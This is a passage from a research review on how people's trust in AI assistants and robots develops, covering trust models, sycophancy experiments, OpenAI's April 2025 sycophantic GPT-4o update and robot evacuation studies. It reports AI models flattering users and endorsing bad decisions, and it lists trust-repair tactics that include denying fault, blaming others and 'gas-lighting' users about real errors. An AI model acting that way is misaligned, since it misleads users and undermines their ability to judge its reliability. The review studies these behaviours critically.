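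If she had seen 1,000 tasks at 90% reliability before the decline, she would need about 867. In this model the delay grows almost in proportion to the length of the good record, because old successes count as much as recent ones. With Lee and Moray's fixed fraction, the delay would not depend on how long the system had worked well. If trust closed 5% of the gap to its new level with each task, it would fall from 0.77 to 0.50 in about 16 tasks.

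If Guo and Yang's rule held for people whose systems change, those who had used an early version for a long time would be slow to notice that an update had made it worse. Under the fixed-fraction rule, a long history would not slow them down. Guo and Yang's data can't show which rule holds in this case, because the drones' reliability never changed during a session. Guo and Yang list constant ability as a limitation of their model.

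Other experiments give mixed evidence. Lee and See cite a study by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which trust dropped quickly once performance declined, whether participants believed they had delegated the work to a machine or a person. They also cite Fox and Boehm-Davis, who found that trust is more resilient when a system starts reliable and gets worse than when it starts unreliable and gets better. These experiments don't cover a user with a year of daily experience. A sensible user might also react more sharply than either equation allows. Five failures in ten tasks would be very unlikely at 90% reliability, so she might conclude that the system had changed and disregard its earlier record.

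Reports from other people could also shorten the delay. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the model to include indirect experience. When a teammate reports how much she trusts a drone, the listener adjusts her own trust in proportion to the difference between their ratings and to how much she trusts the teammate. In an experiment with 15 pairs of people and two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%, the extension reduced the model's error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. Some improvement was to be expected, because the extended model had two extra adjustable numbers per drone for each person and was fitted to the same ratings used to measure its error. Still, a bookkeeper who hears that a colleague's AI assistant has started losing invoices can lower her trust in her own assistant without waiting for it to make the same mistake.

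### Early and late failures

In Guo and Yang's model, the order of events does not affect the final level of trust. The user in the example ends at 0.71 whether the failure comes before or after the ten successes. Under Lee and Moray's rule, older evidence counts for less, so a recent failure should lower trust more than an early one. But a bad start could also keep trust low if people stop using the system and never see it improve. Experiments that vary the timing of failures can help separate these possibilities.

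In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) ran a study with 364 people, who played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. The system made either no mistakes or one, which came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The mistake was always a false alarm, either mild or severe. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image.

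On a five-point scale, average trust was only slightly higher after an early mistake (3.11) than after a late one (3.01). Trust was lowest after a severe late mistake (2.72), compared with 3.35 after a mild late one, which suggests that severity mattered more than timing alone. Guo and Yang's model does not account for severity because it counts every failure equally.

The statistical evidence for a pure order effect is weaker than it appears from the averages. All the significant differences Freel and colleagues list come from the military setting and are between the severe late mistake and either mild mistakes or none. None compares a severe late mistake with the same mistake made early, which is the comparison needed to isolate the effect of order. People who saw the late mistake also rated the system immediately afterwards, with no chance to watch it recover. One participant who saw the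 mistake first wrote that the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

Tolmeijer and colleagues varied the order of good and bad advice over a longer period. Their housing experiment had three sessions, and the system gave either all good or all bad advice in each one. Eight groups covered every possible sequence. Among the groups with one good session, people who had it first reported significantly more trust on average than people who had it last. Among the groups with two good sessions, the order made no significant difference.

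Tolmeijer and colleagues averaged trust over all three sessions, so the first result doesn't establish that first impressions last. The average can differ even when the final level is the same. If each session counts as one task in the worked example, a good session followed by two bad ones gives trust of 0.58, 0.41 and 0.32, while two bad sessions followed by a good one give 0.33, 0.25 and 0.32. Both sequences end at the same level, but their averages are 0.44 and 0.30. The example also predicts a higher average for people whose two good sessions came first, but the experiment found no significant difference there. Trust could recover from a poor start, since in the group that began with a bad session it rose after the first good one and again after the second.

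Usage rates show more clearly how a bad start can reinforce itself. In the group that got bad advice every time, 54% of people consulted the system on their first task, but only 29% on their last. If the system had improved by then, most of that group would not have found out. Guo and Yang's model leaves this out because it assumes that people see the result of every task, including those they would have preferred to do themselves.

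The timing of an error can also affect trust and reliance differently. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. Reported trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a system perform well become more tolerant of an occasional error. This resembles the shrinking effect of failures in Guo and Yang's model, although the pattern is clearer in people's reliance than in their reported trust. The University of Zurich's *Patricia Kahr receives her Doctorate!*, a summary of Kahr's wider research, adds that familiarity may help people recover from errors but also risks making them comply uncritically.

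These experiments don't establish a general rule about whether early or late failures are worse. The answer depends on how serious the failure is, whether people keep using the system afterwards, and when researchers ask them about it. That last factor makes it harder for a company to measure its customers' trust accurately. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could arrange a system's outputs to end with good ones, which might raise trust without changing accuracy.

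### Trust in language models

Language models make it harder for people to learn from success and failure, because a draft letter can be good in parts and an error in a summary may never be noticed. Guo and Yang's model assumes that each result is either a success or a failure and that people find out immediately, as participants do with a drone's threat alert. It therefore applies less well to language models.

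Regular users tend to report more trust. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed 115 people, mostly young adults, and found that frequent users trusted the chatbot more than infrequent users. People who reported a better understanding of language models trusted it less. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether use raised trust or whether trusting people used the chatbot more.

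Studies that follow the same people over time avoid that problem. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session. They also felt closer to it, which may be a separate source of trust. *Authorship Drift* (2026) measured trust during a single session in which 302 people wrote with the help of a language model. Trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale. At that rate, it would go from the bottom of the scale to the top in about 54 turns, so the rise would have to level off in longer use.

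The same participants lost confidence in their own ability at almost the same rate, 0.115 points per turn, although those with higher trust lost less. According to Lee and See, people are more inclined to rely on automation when they trust it and doubt themselves. Writers who lose confidence in themselves could therefore come to rely on the model more even if their trust in it stayed constant. A developer who saw only the growing reliance might wrongly attribute all of it to trust.

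Longer experience can also reduce people's trust in a system. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) asked students about GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, after they first tried it and again after extended use. After the first try, trust had risen for 49.3% of them and fallen for 16.9%. After extended use, it had risen for 39.4% and fallen for 36.6%. The shift was statistically significant, and it suggests that a short trial can overstate how much people will eventually trust a system.

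*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for longer studies, partly because initial excitement can distort people's views of a tool before those views stabilise. Such studies are hard to run, partly because researchers have to cope with updates to the system during the study.

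## Trust that comes from friendliness and attachment

In Guo and Yang's model, a person's trust depends only on how often a system succeeds or fails. Someone who talks to an assistant every day also finds out whether it is pleasant, remembers her, seems to understand her and takes her side. These qualities aren't good evidence that its answers are right, but any of them might make her trust it more.

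AI companions are chatbots sold as friends. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes interviews by Skjuve and colleagues in which users reported that trust and self-disclosure in these relationships grew over time. It also cites Xie and Pentina, who found that distressed and isolated people could become attached to the companion app Replika when it gave them emotional support. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

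### Relationship equity

In human teams, people often forgive a mistake by a colleague they like. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, propose that something similar happens between people and machines. They describe relationship equity, an emotional resource that predicts how much goodwill two partners have towards each other. Positive acts increase it, negative acts reduce it, and its level affects how each partner interprets what the other does next. A relationship with high equity can withstand a mistake that would badly damage one where equity is already negative.

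The idea draws on Gottman's research on couples, which plots a running total of positive minus negative expressions over a conversation. De Visser and colleagues suggest measuring equity as the area under that line, which makes early events count for more. If each good day adds 1 and each bad day subtracts 1, five good days and five bad days bring the total back to zero in either order. But the daily totals add up to 25 if the good days come first and −25 if the bad days do.

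This model counts jokes and apologies as well as results, unlike Guo and Yang's. If every act has the same weight, an assistant that matches 20 payments correctly and makes no small talk has a running total of +20, and so does one that matches 12 correctly and 8 incorrectly but makes 16 friendly remarks.

The theory also predicts that partners with high equity will make fewer formal agreements about who checks what and correct each other less. This saves time for colleagues who know each other's work. For the bookkeeper, a pleasant year with her assistant would weaken the checks she uses to judge its accuracy.

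De Visser and colleagues list ways to raise and lower trust. Trust repair raises trust that is too low, usually after a mistake. The machine can apologise, promise to improve or explain what went wrong. The list also includes denying fault, blaming someone else and "gas-lighting", or stating that no error occurred. If an assistant convinced the bookkeeper that an error she had correctly spotted wasn't one, her trust in it would rise but would reflect its reliability less accurately.

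Trust dampening lowers trust that is too high, for instance after a machine makes a lucky guess or a mistake that nobody notices. The machine can report low confidence, state its limits, ask for help, or show its past performance and what a failure looks like. Ideally it would predict its failures and lower expectations beforehand, though too many needless warnings could make people trust it too little. Vendors have a much stronger commercial reason to repair low trust than to dampen high trust.

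Relationship equity is still a proposal. De Visser and colleagues call their concepts theoretical, leave open how to measure trust, and offer ten propositions for others to test. They cite evidence that the balance of positive and negative behaviour predicts how couples fare and how well human teams perform. Researchers have also tested some of the methods separately. A later paper by de Visser, Momen and colleagues, *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (2023), reports an experiment in which people supervised four drones, one of them faulty. Participants who received information about each drone's performance trusted the faulty one much less than the others. But some of their distrust spread to the three perfect drones, which they trusted less than other participants did when all the drones were perfect.

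### Weeks of conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large experiments on the subject, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The experiment followed 981 people for four weeks and covered more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

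The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four main outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition, but this doesn't show whether heavy use harmed them or people who were already struggling used it more. Trust was not one of the main outcomes, but it predicted one of them. Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent on it. Trust may therefore lead to attachment as well as result from it.

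Kirk and colleagues changed the chatbot's manner more strongly. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The five versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

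| What participants reported | Difference, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 |
| The model was likeable | +5.4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |

Participants relied slightly more on the friendlier models but did not find them more helpful. The measure of reliance combines acting on the model's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it, so it is broader than what Lee and See call reliance. The study mainly measures liking and attachment, so it is indirect evidence about trust.

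The friendlier models' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at the end of conversations grew, mainly in the last week. The effects were strongest for moderately friendly models, and the most extreme version put people off.

Kirk and colleagues gave some models access to the user's earlier chats. Participants noticed, rating these models' memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for models without access, but access had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model. Friendly models without any memory still seemed more personalised than cold ones, so an assistant can apparently give people the impression that it knows them without storing anything about them.

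*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) isolated the effect of empathy in a six-week trial comparing empathetic and non-empathetic versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. The empathetic version did better on a measure of trust, but empathy had no consistent effect on people's overall perceptions of the chatbot. Ratings improved modestly with each week of use, which the study interprets as growing rapport. However, eighteen participants did not complete all six weeks, and if the least satisfied people left, their departure could explain part of the improvement.

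In a single session, superficial warmth can backfire. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people to decide on a flood-defence budget for a fictional city. Participants first read experts' advice to approve it, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The arguments were always the same, but some assistants added greetings, praise and emojis. Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive, and it had no detectable effect on people's decisions and no detectable indirect effect through trust. In every group, most people who initially approved the budget changed their minds, so the assistant was influential even without warmth.

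When *The Decision to Verify* (2026) asked people about using a chatbot to look up information, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those saw it as a drawback. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

### Agreement and flattery

Agreement seems to affect trust more reliably than tone does. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested its effects in three experiments with 2,405 people.

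In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from an online forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

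The trust questionnaire measured performance trust (whether the model is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous) and moral trust (qualities such as truthfulness and integrity). In the live chats and in one of the imagined disputes, people rated the flattering version 6% to 8% higher on performance trust and 6% to 9% higher on moral trust. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A single exchange with it made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise.

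The increase in performance trust is a particular problem for the proposal because participants had no evidence that the flattering version was more capable, and in the imagined disputes its verdict contradicted the consensus. A warmer tone had no significant effect on performance trust. It had only a modest effect on moral trust, and that effect depended on whether the reply agreed with the user.

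These experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so part of the gap may come from people rating a critic lower. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral version and gave every model the same instructions on tone. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

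Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to act on its advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, faster in the sycophantic group, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, these participants were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. Feeling understood statistically explained 59% of the difference from the neutral group on this measure, and finding the conversations helpful explained 48%, with some overlap. In a separate one-session study with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic version higher for emotional support but not for information. So the help people valued in the longer trial may have been more emotional than informative.

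### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained that May how users' approval had become part of the model's training.

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

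OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April. Over the next few days people posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas, and one user reported that it had applauded a decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and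 to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics were good.

The proposal assumes the system has a fixed level of trustworthiness, which users gradually discover. In this case, users' reactions also changed the system. If 80% of users approved of a flattering wrong answer and 70% approved of an unwelcome correct one, training on approval alone would favour the wrong answer. Users would then have a less accurate model that they liked more. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest a further problem with quick ratings, because developers collect them at the stage when a friendly manner is most appealing.

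### Would this trust fall if accuracy fell?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes close to applying the causal test for warranted trust. Its participants received advice from an assistant that was helpful, mixed or mostly wrong. They rated the mostly wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one. They also liked the mostly wrong assistant less, so how much people like an assistant can depend on whether it is right.

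Even so, when people disagreed with the mostly wrong assistant on the final trial, it persuaded them 61% of the time, significantly more often than chance. Their stated trust passed the causal test better than their behaviour did. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap when they told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Those told it came from an AI said they trusted it less, but its flattery swayed them just as much.

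None of the trials that lasted several weeks reduced a chatbot's accuracy after people had grown fond of it. Guo and Yang's model gives a rough idea of what might happen. Take a user who gives successes and failures equal weight, so that her trust eventually equals the system's reliability, *r*. Now suppose that each task also comes with a friendly exchange that counts as half a success. Her trust would instead settle at

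(*r* + 0.5) / 1.5.

For a system that is 90% reliable, her trust would be 0.93, only slightly too high. If reliability fell to 50%, her trust would fall to 0.67, which is 17 points too high. Her trust would still respond to accuracy, so it would be partly warranted, but friendliness would inflate it more as reliability fell.

The calculation assumes that a vendor can add friendliness without affecting accuracy. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training language models to show superficial warmth could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If this effect is common, adding friendliness could raise users' trust while making the system less trustworthy.

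### The case for rapport

Rapport could still help the proposal. If people like an assistant, they might use it long enough to learn what it does well and badly, rather than giving up early as many did in Tolmeijer and colleagues' housing experiment.

The evidence for this is mixed. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they would return to the flattering model, but this was only a stated intention. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. Such trials may be poor tests of persistence, because participants are usually paid to finish. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion report to Fang and colleagues' study, reports that participants received $100 for completing that study. Kirk and colleagues also found that people grew to like the cold, formal models more over the month, so a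 system may not need much charm to keep its users. Flattery would also be a bad way to keep them, because it hides the system's limits, which users are supposed to learn.

Rapport might also make people more willing to report errors. De Visser and colleagues cite research in which showing vulnerability made human teams more effective, and an experiment in which a robot that expressed vulnerability led the people in its group to do the same. Kirk and colleagues' participants were slightly more comfortable sharing personal information with the friendlier models. But sharing personal information with a chatbot is very different from reporting an error to its vendor, and neither experiment measured error reports. Relationship equity predicts the opposite, that people will correct a partner less as goodwill grows, and in April 2025 the complaints about the flattery came from users it had not won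 over.

A third possibility is that an assistant's manner is evidence of its purpose, which is one of the three bases of trust that Lee and See describe. A vendor that wanted only to keep customers happy would have little reason to build an assistant that tells the bookkeeper her favourite supplier is overcharging her. If hers does, she has learned something about what its designers wanted. Greetings and emojis are not evidence of this, because any vendor can add them with almost no effort.

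People often misread such signs when they see only one system. Cheng and colleagues' participants described the flattering model as "objective" and "fair". According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who used the critical model. Honest signals can also reduce trust in a system. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which users trusted an AI search engine less and agreed with it less when it expressed uncertainty in the first person.

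Comparing systems may help people tell an agreeable adviser from an objective one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots in turn, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, typically because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. At least some people could therefore make the distinction when they had alternatives, but the bookkeeper has used only one assistant all year.

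## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

To find out whether someone trusts an assistant the right amount, researchers have to compare that trust with the system's actual reliability. The person's feelings about the assistant are not enough to tell, because someone who is fond of it may still trust it about the right amount, while someone with no feelings about it may misjudge it badly. Lee and See describe how well trust and reliability match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

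### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between trust and reliability. If the bookkeeper's assistant is right 80% of the time, her trust is well calibrated at 80%. Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes. Suppose one assistant is right 50% of the time and another 90%. A user who trusts the first 70% and the second 75% has poor resolution, because her trust rises by only 5 points when reliability rises by 40.

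Specificity describes how much a person's trust varies between a system's functions and with its ability at a given moment. With high functional specificity, the bookkeeper trusts her assistant to different degrees for domestic invoices, foreign invoices and tax categories. With low functional specificity, she has one level of trust for the whole product. People in de Visser and Momen's experiment came close to low functional specificity when one faulty drone made them trust three perfect ones less. With high temporal specificity, the bookkeeper's trust also rises and falls with short-lived changes in what the system can do, such as a drop in accuracy when a supplier sends a blurred scan.

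A user can be right about a system's average reliability and still have poor resolution. Suppose an assistant does 100 tasks, 75 routine and 25 hard.

| Type of task | Number | Accuracy | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 75 | 95% | 3.75 |
| Hard | 25 | 35% | 16.25 |
| All | 100 | 80% | 20 |

A user who trusts the assistant 80% on every task is right about its average reliability, but she trusts it 15 points too little on routine tasks and 45 points too much on hard ones. If she checks nothing, she accepts all 20 errors. A user who checks all 25 hard tasks and corrects every error in them accepts only about 4. A user who checks 25 tasks at random catches only 5 errors on average and accepts the other 15.

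The first user's calibration could also get worse without any change in the assistant. If she is pleased with its work and gives it harder tasks, its overall accuracy falls to 65% once half of its tasks are hard, and her 80% trust is then too high. Gradual use encourages this shift because people tend to start with easy tasks and move on to hard ones.

### Three ways to measure trust

Researchers measure trust by giving people questionnaires, asking them to estimate a system's accuracy, and recording whether they accept or override its advice. These measures can give different results even when everyone answers honestly.

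Lee and See explain why with a model by Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An estimate of accuracy measures a belief, a trust questionnaire measures an attitude, and a choice is behaviour. The bookkeeper might believe that her assistant gets 90% of payments right but feel uneasy because she could lose a client over a mistake. She might intend to check its work, then run out of time and accept everything. Her trust would look high from her estimate, low from her questionnaire, and complete from her behaviour.

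A questionnaire about people's general attitudes can wrongly predict who will notice automation's failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while people with low scores detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they say this needs more research.

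Questionnaire scores are also hard to compare with reliability because the two use different units. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied trust in an AI system that looks for skin cancer and explains its predictions. They put answers to a 30-item trust questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.73. They compared the answers with several measures of performance, including accuracy, precision (the share of the system's cancer warnings that are right) and recall (the share of cancers it detects). But a trust score of 0.73 doesn't mean that a person expects the system to be right 73% of the time. The same person could also look well calibrated against accuracy and badly calibrated against recall.

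Asking people more questions about their trust doesn't necessarily measure it better. Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93.

People's choices don't always show why they made them. If the bookkeeper accepts a match she would have made herself, her choice reveals little about her trust, so cases where she and the assistant disagree are more informative. People's own explanations can also be unreliable. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports that people's recorded movements in evacuation experiments often conflict with what they say they did. Some researchers therefore use more than one measure. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance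 on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, sent people through a virtual maze and recorded both whether they chose a robot as their guide and how much they said they trusted it.

### The evacuation robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a mock fire, including the half who had seen it guide them badly minutes earlier.

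Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study whose volunteers, most of them college students, did not know its real purpose. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some participants, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

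While the participants were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red lights and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead leave through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

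The team also ran smaller follow-up tests in which the robot failed in other ways. In some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told participants it had broken down. In others, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that of 42 participants, 37 followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited beside it and 3 used the marked exit. If that total combines the main experiment and the follow-ups, 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups followed the robot's instructions.

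The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had already proved unreliable. They suggested the robot may have become an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency. Participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. By Lee and See's standard, participants' behaviour showed no resolution between a good guide and a bad one, although it did respond to some failures during use.

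The main result is weaker evidence of overtrust than it appears, because the smoke was in the hallway that led back to the familiar exit. A cautious person might have walked away from the smoke whatever she thought of the robot. The dark room is better evidence, but fewer people faced it. Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, the experiment could not detect smaller differences in trust. Those who had seen the robot fail may have trusted it less, but still enough to follow it.

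The sample was also small. All 13 people who saw the robot perform badly then followed it. Even if only 80% of people would do so, a group of 13 would all follow it about one time in 18.

### Later evacuation experiments

Other studies have found that a robot's mistakes do affect people. Robinette (2015) reported a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task. Wagner describes a later virtual experiment in which a robot guided remote participants to a meeting room, with or without mistakes. An emergency then began, and the robot either led them to an exit or directed them to a chain of other robots. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way. The table gives the share who followed the guidance.

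| What participants had seen | One robot led the way | Several robots gave directions |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | under 12% | 3% |

When one robot led the way and there was no crowd, an earlier mistake cut the share of followers by 15 percentage points. A crowd cut it by 30 points, even when the robot had made no mistake. If the 60% figure had also applied in the 2016 building, the chance of all 13 people following the faulty robot would have been well under 1%. The two settings therefore differed in some way, possibly in how much danger people sensed. Wagner points out that people have a fight-or-flight response only if they believe they may be in danger, and that belief is hard to create on a screen. He also says that physical experiments to confirm his laboratory's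 simulations have had mixed results.

Virtual reality may come closer to a real building. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers published their plan in advance. They repeated an earlier physical evacuation in virtual reality and found that exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot closely matched those in the physical one. They did not test whether people follow a robot after watching it fail.

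In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar and Wagner (2023) returned to a physical building, where nearly 70 participants could follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit or leave the way they had come in. The researchers wanted to record how people move, including their speed and distance from the robot, to make simulated crowds behave more realistically. They did not set out to test the 2016 result.

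Participants in these experiments may also follow the robot because they assume the researchers want them to. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues designed a virtual-reality study to address this problem in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. Participants first explore a building freely for two minutes and learn that they can leave by any visible exit. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated shooting begins. It then gives bad advice and finally tries to lead participants towards the shooter. In a comparison group, the robot switches itself off, which shows what people do without its advice.

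The 2016 experiment had no such group. But everyone in Holbrook and colleagues' design sees the robot make errors, so the design can't measure how much the errors themselves reduce trust. That would also require a group whose robot made no errors.

These experiments raise the possibility that people who build trust gradually learn about a system in calm conditions and then fail to use what they learned in an emergency. The bookkeeper might know that her assistant is bad at foreign payments but still accept its work on one when a supplier threatens to stop deliveries within the hour. A survey taken in calm conditions would not reveal this.

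### Telling users about a system's limits

An obvious way to improve calibration is to tell people what a system does badly. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 people in the UK, who each judged 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. With each prediction, participants saw a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that most influenced the system. They could win a small bonus for estimating the system's accuracy well.

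Five groups received different introductions. The first saw no examples, the second saw examples of confident predictions, the third saw examples of unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

Learning about this weakness had a limited effect. The fifth group's case-by-case ratings differed from those of the group without examples, but the difference in calibration was significant only on some measures of performance (three of the six for trust ratings). Scores on the general trust questionnaire did not differ significantly once the analysis accounted for participants' backgrounds. The study also found no significant difference between the fifth group and the group that saw one example of each kind but no warning, which is the fairest comparison.

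The cases people saw seemed to matter more than the introduction. Differences between the five sets of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust ratings matched performance, while the introductions explained about 3% more. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But part of the 31% could come from the way the match was calculated. If everyone rated their trust at 70, people would appear perfectly calibrated when the system was 70% accurate on their cases and 20 points off when it was 90% accurate. The sets of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

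Calibration did not clearly improve over the 15 cases. This is only weak evidence against learning from experience, because participants never found out the true diagnoses. They also made no medical decisions, so the study could measure changes in their ratings but not in their behaviour.

### Displayed confidence

A system can also report its confidence in each answer, but this confidence needs good resolution too. In the example with 100 tasks, showing 95% on routine tasks and 35% on hard ones would help the user decide which answers to check. A constant 80% would be accurate on average but useless for this purpose.

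Even an informative display may have little influence on users. In the controlled studies that Ventura and colleagues review, people's trust and reliance often depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the accuracy or confidence the system stated. A user who has seen 50 apparently correct answers may therefore ignore a low confidence score on the next one.

Several signals can also contradict each other. For one of the skin-cancer predictions, the cancer score was 98 out of 100, and the area that influenced the system overlapped by 90% with the outline an expert had drawn. But the reliability score was only 11, which meant the image was unlike those the system had learned from. Someone who looked only at the first two numbers would have trusted the prediction, even though the third was a reason to be careful.

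Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the system's. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces overreliance and can improve the joint performance of people and AI. Unlike the warning about the skin-cancer system, it has changed what people do as well as how they rate the system. But it takes time, because the user has to do the task, or at least seriously attempt it, before getting help. The bookkeeper could hardly do this for every payment, but she could do it for the few large foreign ones.

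### Monitoring trust during work

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a test system that estimates a user's trust during a task and responds when that trust seems too high or too low. Fifteen people, in three groups of five, used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal work, for a total of 144 recorded steps.

The system calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The human score depends mostly on whether the person accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly on ratings given after each one. The machine score is meant to represent the chatbot's trustworthiness. If the human score exceeds the machine score by more than a set margin of 0.06 to 0.08, the system classifies the user as trusting too much and displays the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes."

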